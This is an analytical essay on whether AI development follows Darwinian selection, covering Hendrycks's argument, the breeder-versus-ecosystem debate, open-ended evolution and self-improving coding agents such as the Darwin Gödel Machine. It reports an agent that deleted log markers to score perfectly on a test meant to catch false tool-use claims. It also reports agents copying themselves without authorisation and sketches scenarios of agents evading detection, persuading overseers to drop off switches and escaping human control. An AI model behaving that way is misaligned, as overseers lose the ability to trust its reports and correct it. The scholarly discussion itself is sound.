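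In Hendrycks's account, people make every decision, so he also has to explain why they would not simply choose safe AI. He argues that competition narrows their choices, leading them to reduce supervision even if they don't want less of it for its own sake. For example, after its AI has produced good advertisements for a year under detailed instructions, a company may find it cheaper to tell the AI to build on its past successes. Companies that keep supervising closely pay more and lose ground to those that don't. Competing governments face the same pressure.

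Hendrycks points to the history of AI as evidence that this has already begun. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Deep learning later produced far more capable systems whose workings are much harder to understand. This history fits his account, but it also fits a simpler one in which developers wanted capability and accepted opacity to get it. Telling the two apart would require cases in which developers preferred the more transparent system but gave it up because a rival chose a less transparent one.

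Hendrycks says that natural selection depends on competition and that global coordination could prevent it. This is too strong if "competition" only means unequal reproduction, because some AI systems would still be copied more than others even if every company cooperated. But coordination could change the criteria by which systems are selected, since a company that does not fear its rivals is freer to copy the safer of two systems.

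It is also unclear what selection acts on. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a whole trained model as the organism and all existing models and their variants as the population. On this view, training a model counts as development, like the growth of an animal, and selection happens when people copy, modify or abandon finished models. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who holds instead that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures".

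These views mostly describe different stages, since training adjusts parameters and companies later keep or retire whole models. But *Task Ecologies* also equates fitness with benchmark performance, which is a poor substitute for counting descendants. A high-scoring model can have no successors because it costs too much to run, and developers may adapt a weaker one thousands of times because its weights are free.

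### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich accept that a market in AI can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but argue that we can infer little from this about what will evolve, because so many different processes satisfy those conditions. They use a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which places populations in a "Darwinian space" according to how strongly they show various features of natural selection. Populations range from clear cases of natural selection to marginal ones.

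One feature is how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics. In the earlier example of copies that land on fast servers at random, success depended on location, so the population would score low on this feature. Another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape. On a smooth landscape, a small change in design makes a small difference to success, so a population can improve step by step. Hintze's first lineage of self-reproducing models had a very rugged landscape, since none of the altered offspring in the samples worked.

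A third feature is reproductive specialisation. Animals have germ cells, which can give rise to offspring, and body cells, which cannot. A commercial AI model has a similar division if the developer builds every new version from a master file, because the thousands of instances that serve customers then leave no descendants. An agent that copies itself together with its memory removes this division, because the instance that did the work also reproduces.

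Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the features below, on which they think AI development differs from natural selection in the wild.

| Feature | Clear case of natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | Also from unrelated systems, including competitors' |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Source of changes | Undirected mutation and recombination | Engineers who can partly predict the effects |
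| Choice of survivors | Blind | People with foresight |

The first row is weaker evidence for their view than the others, because exchange between lineages can speed up adaptation. They argue that selection weakens when lineages exchange improvements freely, because the lines of descent become tangled. But bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics by taking genes from quite different lineages, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation. An AI system that could find and add code from elsewhere would have the same advantage.

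### Domestication

The last row matters most to Boudry and Friederich. Even if variation is completely random, a person who decides which variants reproduce can determine what evolves. They call this domestication, which they define, as biologists commonly do, by control over reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so many biologists regard cats as only partly domesticated. A population that escapes human control of its reproduction becomes feral.

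Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders who select deliberately, moved on to people who change a breed without meaning to by favouring certain animals, and then turned to nature. Lewontin's conditions cover all three. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument, by showing that AI development meets the minimal conditions, which breeding also meets, and then predicting the results of blind selection. They note that in an appendix he defends ignoring the difference between breeding and blind selection, on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology.

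The objection succeeds against any argument that goes straight from Lewontin's conditions to dangerous AI, because wolves and lapdogs both meet those conditions. But Hendrycks also argues that competition pushes people to select for things they would not otherwise choose, and the charge of changing definitions does not refute that argument.

Boudry and Friederich respond with the history of other technologies. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that led to costly legal settlements and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors, because it has far more uses and its workings are opaque. The comparison also depends on passengers and courts being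 able to recognise an unsafe airline, and buyers cannot select against a fault in an AI system if they have no way of noticing it.

Müller and colleagues object that people can judge complex AI only by its behaviour. Part of their objection is about whether breeders who do not understand what they are breeding are really in control. Boudry agrees that people can do little more, but replies that dog breeders did the same for millennia without knowing any genetics. Those breeders still chose which dogs mated, so ignorance of the underlying mechanism does not make selection blind.

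Selection by humans can still produce dangerous results. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. They also say that a domesticated system need not be safe, since an army could breed AI to be lethal.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a similar distinction in different terms. According to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, in a breeder scenario people impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a magazine version of Boudry's argument, treats it as common ground that selection alone does not make AI selfish or dangerous, and that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and who controls reproduction.

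Boudry illustrates the distinction with examples from their article. Genetic algorithms, which date from the 1960s, are breeding because a programmer sets the measure of success and the computer reproduces whatever scores well. Tierra is an ecosystem, even though it ran safely inside one computer, because nobody specified which programs to favour. The term describes how selection works and does not imply that anything has escaped. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as moving closer to an ecosystem, while Boudry classes it as breeding because people set its benchmarks.

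In a breeder scenario, the breeder controls both the selection criteria and reproduction, but it is possible to control one without the other. In the market experiment, Pilgrim and colleagues controlled all the copying, but they wrote payment rules instead of specifying which prompts should win. Agents never learned the rules and received no feedback. The programmers were breeders in that they could stop the process or change the rules at any time, but the winning prompts emerged from the market, as they would in an ecosystem.

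Control over variation is separate from control over selection. In Harris's model, people control fitness while the programs design their own successors. Boudry and Friederich raise the possibility that advanced AI systems could instead escape human control and plan their own evolution. Such systems would no longer be domesticated, but selection among them would not be blind either, so they would not clearly fit either the breeder or the ecosystem model. Whether they were dangerous would depend on what they were selecting for.

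Müller and colleagues worry most that a breeder scenario may not last. A figure reproduced by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research contrasts AI with livestock. Farmers have bred animals and plants for traits, such as better milk in cows, that do not affect human control over their reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, and Müller and colleagues argue that this closes "the very gap that enables human control". If they are right, developers would gradually lose control as they succeed in breeding more capable AI.

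Boudry answers that people have selected chess programs for cognitive capacity for decades, and that these programs far surpass grandmasters without having become harder to control. The example shows that a system can become more capable in one area without gaining any drive to escape. But a chess program only chooses moves, whereas developers select agents for writing code and operating computers, skills an agent would need to copy itself onto another machine. The experiments in unauthorised copying that Müller and colleagues cite in their reply to Boudry show that some agents are already skilled enough to do this. An agent with these skills will not necessarily use them unprompted, but having them removes one of the barriers to a shift from breeding by people to natural selection in an ecosystem.

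Rana and Singh consider the distinction useful but too vague to govern by, and propose checking a deployment for five properties:

- **Replication.** The system can copy itself or create new instances on its own.
- **Heredity.** Prompts, memories, tools, code or other components persist from one version to the next.
- **Variation.** The system can change through rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
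- **Selection.** Rewards, benchmarks, markets, survival or something else favours some variants.
- **Access.** The system can reach browsers, cloud computers, robots or institutional workflows.

Heredity, variation and selection are close to Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, and a well-run breeding programme would meet all three. The list includes both a company's benchmark and an agent's ability to evade removal as selection pressures. Replication and access are therefore the main criteria that distinguish breeding from an ecosystem. An inspector can check both without first deciding whether the process is truly Darwinian.

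### Many breeders or an ecosystem

The distinction is hardest to apply to open-weight models. Anyone can download, copy and modify their published weights, and people share agent templates in much the same way. No company controls which versions spread. Müller and colleagues, in a passage Boudry quotes, say that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", because users, hobbyists and competitors all shape fitness. They add that the conditions for going feral are "not hypothetical" where control is decentralised. That goes further than their general position, which Boudry summarises as a warning that AI is approaching uncontrolled evolution but has not reached it.

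Boudry replies that breeding by many uncoordinated people is still breeding. Medieval farmers developed their crops without a central plan, and thousands of people shaped dog breeds through separate, often unconscious decisions. He thinks decentralisation may even help. If people want different things from AI, selection will pull lineages in different directions, and no single type, such as a selfish one, is likely to take over everywhere.

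Müller and colleagues also point out that selection happens at several stages. A developer may select for docility, but a platform that hosts the model may then favour versions that hold users' attention or get past filters, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacks. Boudry accepts that this could do harm. He compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, and says the harm comes from human intentions rather than blind evolution.

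This last reply works better for the criminal than for the ordinary user. A criminal who breeds a model for attacks gets what they wanted. But suppose a million people each keep whichever of two assistants they find more pleasant to talk to, and the pleasant one is slightly more flattering. After many rounds of modification and choice, the most popular assistants could be extreme flatterers. Users would have made each choice deliberately, but no user would have wanted that result and no company would have planned it. This is Darwin's middle case, in which people alter a breed without intending to.

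Imitation weakens individual control further. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who each choose an AI model and give it general instructions, then leave it to act with little supervision. Users whose assistants do badly tend to copy the choices of users whose assistants do well. These users select for results without examining how an assistant achieved them. If cheating improves results and nobody notices it, they will spread cheating while believing that they have copied a good set-up.

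Boudry's point about diversity holds only for traits on which people's preferences differ. Dog breeds vary enormously in size and shape, but most tolerate humans because breeders have widely selected against dogs that attack people. Shared preferences could also make AI lineages alike, in good or bad ways. Obedience will spread through very different lineages if nearly all users want a model that obeys them, but thorough safety checks could disappear just as widely if nearly all users favour whatever is cheapest to run.

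Two questions distinguish the positions more clearly than their labels do. The first is what would happen if people stopped copying the models. Open-weight models would stop spreading, just as dogs would stop producing pedigree litters without breeders, whereas a feral population would keep reproducing. By this test, Boudry is right that open-weight models remain domesticated as long as people start each copy. The second question is whether anyone can change the direction of selection for the whole population. A company can do this for a model it keeps on its own servers, but nobody can do it for a model that thousands of strangers have already downloaded, so Müller and colleagues' comparison with ecology fits that case better.

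An agent that could copy itself onto new computers would change the answer to the first question, though the change might be hard to see at first. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI populations after human control ends. Under human control, AI types that act on their own behalf reproduce less, so the population is largely aligned with human interests when control ends. The population does not change immediately when this penalty disappears. In an example with six types, occasional shocks favour the more aligned types for a while, and the less aligned types become more common during long periods of calm.

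How fast a variant spreads depends heavily on the size of its advantage. In the earlier example, the rare variant grew 50% faster than the common one and needed about 11 generations to reach half the population. With an advantage of only 1%, it would need about 460. Those generations could pass in days if each takes only as long as copying a file, but they could take years if each needs a training run. For most of that time the population would look much as its breeders left it, so good behaviour soon after an escape would be weak evidence about what selection would eventually favour.

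## Open-ended evolution and bounded search

Once a fitter variant has taken over a population, selection has little effect until another variant appears. Some evolving populations soon run out of useful new variants, while life on Earth has kept producing them for billions of years. Open-ended evolution keeps producing new kinds of adaptation, with no fixed end point. A bounded search stops when it finds the best answer available to it, or gets stuck before that.

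Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this difference matters for safety. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they suggest that AI complex enough to evolve towards further complexity may be a more critical milestone than artificial general intelligence, which they call an arbitrary threshold. If they are right, a law could perhaps allow bounded evolution and forbid the open-ended kind. That would require a workable definition of "open-ended" and evidence that only open-ended evolution is dangerous.

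### Rival definitions

The term comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce lifelike processes in computers. The simplest definition requires only continuing novelty. According to *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023), a process is open-ended for an observer if, after any given moment, it will eventually produce something the observer counts as new. Such a process has to run forever and produce infinitely many distinct things, so no finite experiment can show that a process qualifies. Trivial processes can also meet the definition, such as a program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on for an observer who counts every number as new.

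*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) describes another definition, based on evolutionary principles, in which an open-ended system generates diverse and increasingly complex behaviours or solutions. Deciding how to measure complexity is difficult. The parasites in Tierra, Ray's world of self-copying programs, were shorter than the programs they exploited. Measured by program length, they were less complex, yet they introduced a new way of life to the population.

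Measures of diversity can conflict as well. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (Jain, Reimers and Nichele, 2026) describes a simulation of a grid in which every living cell carries its own tiny neural network. A cell persists by copying a living neighbour's network, with random changes to the weights. Of 24 configurations that ran for 1,000 generations, 20 sustained themselves. Settings that increased the diversity of the cells' visible states reduced the diversity of their networks, and vice versa, so the same change could look like progress or decline depending on the measure. A measure can also miss most of the variation. If each of a network's 40 mutable weights has a 2% chance of changing when a cell copies it, 55.4% of copies will differ from the original, but an observer who tracks only three of the weights will notice a change in 5.9% of copies.

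Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, require novelty that an observer can learn from. Their observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts, which can be anything from aircraft designs to strategies for a game. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number $T$, with an error of $\ell(t,T)$. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every $T > t$, there is a still later artifact $T'$ that is harder to predict:

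$$\mathrm{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathrm{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if a longer history always helps, so that for any $t < t' < T$:

$$\mathrm{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathrm{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. A television showing random noise stops being novel once an observer has learned the statistics of the noise. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it may stay novel, but it is no longer learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

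Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot learn from the designs, and a superintelligent alien finds nothing new in them, so the system is open-ended only for someone in between, such as an engineering student. Open-endedness also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, kept acquiring surprising skills for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended over that time horizon.

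Researchers have not settled on any of these definitions, and the choice changes which systems count as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues consider the Go program AlphaGo open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised human experts and that they could learn from. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define open-endedness as continual invention "without a fixed objective or predefined end". AlphaGo does not fit that definition because it had the fixed objective of winning at Go.

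### Tierra and Avida

Ray started Tierra with a single program that could copy itself. The parasites that evolved from it had lost the code for copying and ran the copying code of neighbouring programs instead. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and hyper-parasites appeared that exploited the parasites. Ray had not specified any of these developments. Each new type changed the conditions for the others, since a parasite does well only while it has enough hosts. Selection could therefore favour new traits without anyone adding a task.

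Artificial-life researchers generally think evolution in Tierra levelled off: later programs mostly varied earlier strategies and did not keep adding new ones. Competition between programs produced parasites but was apparently not enough to keep evolution open-ended.

Avida, a later system developed by Charles Ofria, Christoph Adami and colleagues, also contains programs that copy themselves with errors. In experiments published in 2003, Richard Lenski, Ofria and colleagues gave programs extra processor time if they performed logical operations on numbers. The ancestral program could copy itself but couldn't perform any of these operations. Some populations evolved the hardest one, "equals", which checks whether two binary numbers match digit by digit. It evolved from simpler operations that had already earned rewards, and some of the mutations that led to it were harmful when they first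 appeared. When the experimenters rewarded only "equals", no population evolved it.

These experiments show how selection can build a complex ability that could not arise in one step. But the experimenters rewarded only a fixed list of operations, so a program that could perform all of them could gain little except speed and efficiency.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system evolves coding agents and keeps them in an archive, which starts with a single agent: a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing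 files. It then repeats five steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The program picks an agent from the archive at random. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many working offspring are less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. **Find a weakness.** The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes one feature to add.
3. **Rewrite the code.** The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the new agent.
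4. **Test the offspring.** The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it shows basic competence, it gets a larger set.
5. **Store or discard it.** The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The language model's weights never change. Offspring inherit the code around the model, including its tools and its procedure for doing a task. After 80 rounds, the best agent could edit files more precisely, make several attempts at a problem and use another model to pick the best one. It solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that the search had not used. With that model,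 the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

The archive of earlier agents mattered as much as the rewriting. Without it, each agent replaced its predecessor, and one bad change made every later improvement harder. Keeping earlier agents let the search follow a line that looked unpromising. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, much as the lineage that evolved "equals" in Avida included harmful mutations. Better agents leave more offspring, so selection takes place, but the archive also keeps the weaker agents that scarcity would otherwise displace, and people can return to any earlier version.

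### The 2026 successors

Later systems changed how agents choose parents, learn from failure or exchange discoveries. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places the Huxley-Gödel Machine in the same line of work. This system scores an agent by how well its descendants perform as a group. That measure is closer to biological fitness than the agent's own score is, but it still counts success on tests, not the number of descendants.

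*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets lineages learn from each other. The system picks two parents at a time and gives each the records of what both tried. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has an agent compare its failures on several tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage. If the other agent succeeded, the failing agent works out what the other did differently and adapts the idea to its own code.

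*Hyperagents* makes the largest change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent follows a fixed procedure to look for its next improvement. A hyperagent can change both that procedure and the way it solves tasks.

| System | Test | First agent | Best agent | Language model during testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | o3-mini |
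| Hyperagents | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% | Same settings as the Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Group-Evolving Agents | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 71.0% | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Polyglot | 38.2% | 88.3% | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |

The rows are not directly comparable, because Group-Evolving Agents and the Mendel Gödel Machine used newer models than the other two systems. Weng and colleagues also switched to a stronger model for the last part of each run, which accounts for some of the rise. Their comparison with the Darwin Gödel Machine's method is better evidence, because they gave that method the same models and let it produce as many agents. It reached only 56.7% on SWE-bench and 68.3% on Polyglot, so sharing discoveries between lineages seems to help a good deal.

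Hyperagents also improved outside coding. On one task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, accuracy rose from 0 to 71%. Part of that gain came from learning to answer in the required format, which the first agent never did. In a more revealing test, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze their improvement procedures, and had them build agents to grade solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. Within 50 attempts, the evolved procedures produced graders with a median accuracy of 63%, while the original procedure stayed at 0.

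This is evidence that a lineage can inherit a general skill at improving itself, but weaker evidence that improvement will accelerate. The inherited skill gave hyperagents a head start, but when the procedures could keep changing for 200 attempts, those with the skill reached 64% and those that started from nothing reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Whether these systems are open-ended

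The paper that introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine has "open-ended evolution" in its title. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls Hyperagents and a similar system "fully open-ended". Zhang and colleagues, however, write in *Hyperagents* that their own results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, because the tasks, the underlying models and the evaluation method were all fixed.

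A fixed test limits novelty as well as the score. Weng and colleagues' system favours agents that are unlike the rest of the archive, but it compares them only by which tasks in a set they solve, so a new ability that none of the tasks requires does not count as novel. With ten tasks, the system could distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of agent, one for each combination of successes and failures, and the search would eventually stop finding agents that count as novel.

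To explain why comparing agents should help, Liu and colleagues model each agent as a string of zeros and ones. They measure progress by how many digits differ from those of a perfect program, so improvement ends when none differ. The model may describe coding tests well, but it is a model of bounded search.

In practice, most self-improvement loops quickly level off, according to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. One remedy is to let the tasks evolve along with the agents. POET, a system that Hughes and colleagues discuss, pairs agents with simulated terrains that also change. Agents that move between terrains can eventually master some that direct training cannot solve. But POET can generate only certain kinds of terrain, and Hughes and colleagues expect it to level off once its agents can cross all of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest evolving the tasks as future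 work for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and say that "true open-ended processes" are not tied to a single objective.

### Breeding, or a step towards an ecosystem

Müller and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine as "edging closer" to an ecosystem, emphasising that its search improves the system's own coding ability as well as its test scores. The agents use that ability to write their offspring, so each generation can become better at producing the next.

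Boudry objects that people chose SWE-bench and Polyglot, and that success on these tests largely determines which agents reproduce. None of the agents copies itself in the wild or has escaped the standard that people set. The system's design supports his objection, because the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents lie outside the code that the agents can edit.

Both descriptions are accurate because they concern different parts of the process. The agents now control variation, since they decide what to change, while people still control selection. Hyperagents extend the agents' control by letting them rewrite how they generate changes, but in the main experiments they do not alter selection. Zhang and colleagues have also run preliminary experiments in which the system can alter how it chooses parents. If that became standard, Boudry's argument would depend only on the tests.

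In the abstract that The Living Library reprinted, Müller and colleagues also list "self-rewarding and self-deploying agents" among the trends pushing AI towards open-ended evolution. An agent that scores its own work removes people from the test, and one that deploys itself removes them from reproduction. The Darwin Gödel Machine does neither. Its agents design their own offspring, but people still control which of them are kept.

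### "Open-ended" as a legal line

A law against open-ended evolution would not cover bounded evolution, which can do serious harm. Bacteria can become resistant to penicillin by acquiring an enzyme that breaks the drug down. This narrow adaptation has an obvious end point, because once nearly all the bacteria make the enzyme, selection can do little more to spread it. But patients whom penicillin would have cured can still die. Similarly, a population of AI agents that evolved to get past one security system and then stopped evolving could remain a problem for as long as people relied on that system.

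A defender of the line could reply that bacteria are dangerous only because of their long prior evolution. Boudry makes a related argument about the virus that causes COVID-19. Müller and colleagues had warned that AI might be close to a "Wuhan moment", and he answered that the virus's lineage had been evolving in wild animals for many millions of years. He thinks the dangerous design work happens during evolution in the wild, not in "sandboxed self-improvement loops". Müller and colleagues accept this history but say that their comparison was about prevention, since people knew how such diseases emerge and could have regulated more strictly.

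Boudry's argument is persuasive for a digital organism that starts from almost nothing, like the ancestor in Tierra, but less so for a language model, which learns from human writing and code before any selection among agents begins. The Darwin Gödel Machine went from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench in only 80 rounds because its model could already program. A model that could already break into computers might likewise become much better at it through only a short, bounded search.

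Bounded searches have already produced results that their designers did not want. Lo and Zhao describe an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine that aimed to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. The evaluation detected false claims using markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the markers and got a perfect score, so the search had reached its end point by the test's standard, but the agent had not fixed the problem. Lo and Zhao's mathematical model supports a broader concern that, when a test measures the wrong thing, a more effective search raises the score faster without producing the behaviour people want.

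Open-ended search is not necessarily dangerous. A ban on it would have covered AlphaGo under Hughes and colleagues' definition, even though AlphaGo only discovered ways to win a board game. A version of Tierra that never stopped producing new parasites could also be harmless, as long as its programs stayed on the computer running it.

A sandbox confines the search, but people can take the results out. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in isolation, with time limits and human monitoring. They found no sign of malicious behaviour and did not use the evolved agents on real projects. Yet the best agent's design also worked with other language models, so anyone with a copy of its code could use it elsewhere. The risk from that would depend on what the agent could do and who was using it, not on whether the search that produced it could have gone on forever.

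A regulator would also struggle to tell which systems were open-ended. If the definition requires endless novelty, no inspection can last long enough to confirm it. A time limit makes the test possible but easy to manipulate, because a developer could let a system's novelty level off before the inspection and give it richer tasks afterward.

Hughes and colleagues point out that, under the definition based on learning, a system is no longer open-ended for people once its products become too complex for them to understand, because it is no longer learnable for them. They add that such a system may also be unsafe. A law that used their definition with human observers would stop applying to a system just as people lost the ability to follow what it was doing.

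## Whether selection produces dangerous traits

The evolution criterion assumes that undirected evolution will tend to produce harmful AI. Getting from selection to harm takes three premises:

1. Selection favours variants that spread.
2. The traits that help AI systems spread include evading removal, deceiving people and taking resources.
3. AI systems with these traits harm people.

Almost by definition, selection favours variants that spread, although a variant that spreads quickly at first can still lose in the long run. The argument depends mostly on the claim that selection also favours evasion, deception and acquiring resources, which may be true only in some environments. How much harm these traits do depends on the system's capabilities and on whether it needs people to survive.

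Hendrycks supports the claim that selection produces dangerous traits with an example of two companies. One tells its agent not to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when nobody will notice, so Hendrycks expects it to perform better. He also expects agents to last longer if they work their way into power grids or financial systems, persuade their overseers that an off switch is a liability, or take on human traits that arouse compassion.

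Having more options helps an agent only if it can tell when to use them. If the second agent misjudges its chances and gets caught, its company may pay a fine and lose customers, and other companies will hesitate to copy the agent. Hendrycks's example therefore works best where detection is rare or penalties are small.

### Selfish behaviour and selfish motives

Hendrycks defines behaviour as selfish if it increases the spread of an organism's own information, often at the expense of others. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of grazing animals, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow or sheep is likely to eat it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because a lioness without young cubs is readier to mate. A gene for kindness to all cubs would spread more slowly than a gene for killing rivals' cubs. Neither the fluke nor the lion needs to intend anything about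 its descendants. By this definition, an AI that takes over someone's job often behaves selfishly too, whatever its goals.

Evolutionary selfishness means leaving more copies, which is different from having selfish motives. A mother who cares for her child out of love helps to spread her own genes, though her motive is unselfish. A babysitter who works only for money, and is too busy to have children, has a selfish motive but helps to spread someone else's genes. Similarly, if people prefer to copy AI assistants that care about them, caring is an evolutionarily selfish trait. So evidence that selection favours AI systems that leave more copies does not show that it favours systems that care only about themselves.

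Boudry and Friederich likewise argue that domestic animals' genes being "selfish replicators" in the technical sense does not imply that the animals are selfish or domineering. Boudry adds that describing poodle genes as manipulating people's fondness for fluffy dogs explains nothing beyond the fact that people bred poodles to be fluffy. Müller and colleagues had asked who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicant. Boudry regards their question as a familiar worry about addiction.

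The distinction weakens predictions that evolved AI will crave power. It also means that an AI without cravings could still be dangerous, just as the fluke kills ants without wanting anything from them.

### When people copy the most helpful systems

At present people decide which AI systems to copy, and most of them want systems that help them. Boudry argues that companies, regulators and consumers all push AI towards obedience and cooperation, so much that it becomes annoyingly cautious and flattering. He cites Will Rinehart, who argues that competition to release models has also given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, and that models' scores on alignment tests have risen. An essay on the website Human Progress notes that people bred even aggressive dogs, such as pit bulls, to attack other animals and not their owners.

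This is a serious objection to the claim that the fittest AI systems will be harmful, but people can only reward the helpfulness they notice. Hendrycks lists being useful and merely appearing useful as separate traits that could both help an AI system spread. A rising score on an alignment test is good evidence of better behaviour if the test is hard to fool, but weaker evidence if a system can score well by recognising that it is being tested. Whether helpful systems spread fastest depends on how well buyers and developers can tell real help from apparent help, and on what they pay for.

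### Two markets in arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues showed that the result of selection can depend strongly on payment. Their 20 agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and inherited only their system prompts. In each round, all the agents received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for submitting any answer, and went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

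In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and output tokens were free. In the other, each output token cost one unit and wrong answers were free. The same model also rewrote the prompts for replacement agents. Its instructions were to introduce variation, and they did not mention the market.

The two markets were about equally harsh at first. An agent of average accuracy lost about 215 units a round in the market that charged for errors, and an agent with answers of average length lost about 209 in the market that charged for tokens. To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market and the random-replacement control ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

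| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though that market did not directly reward wrong answers, because the model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Biologists call these correlated traits. The surviving prompts included "Double-check your calculations" where errors cost money and "You are a silent calculator" where tokens did.

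The control condition matters because rewriting might change prompts in a particular direction without selection. For example, a model asked to vary a short prompt may tend to add advice. Random replacement keeps the rewriting and inheritance but removes the link between an agent's behaviour and its number of offspring, so it roughly isolates the transmission term of the Price equation. Accuracy in the control still rose by 29 percentage points. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests), but rewriting may still account for part of the improvement to 94% under selection. Selection probably accounts for the rest, because accuracy ended significantly higher with it than in the control.

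Rewriting cannot explain why accuracy fell to 10%, because accuracy rose when survival was random. Selection for short answers had to overcome any tendency of the rewriting to make prompts more elaborate. Pilgrim and colleagues could attribute every change in the two markets to selection except the increase in token use where errors cost money.

The agents did not know the payment rules, so they could not have planned this. Pilgrim and colleagues say that the cheap, useless agents resemble the selfish ones Hendrycks describes, although no agent pursued its own interest. But the other market used the same procedure and produced agents far more useful than their ancestors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selection can change traits nobody meant to change, but it provides no evidence that selection generally favours selfishness.

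It also involved very little danger. A service that gets nine sums in ten wrong is a bad product, and customers who check the answers will leave. The result is more worrying for work that customers cannot or do not check, especially as most AI providers charge for tokens or limit them. How quickly other systems would change in this way is uncertain, because Pilgrim and colleagues used one model, and chose the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds after a pilot.

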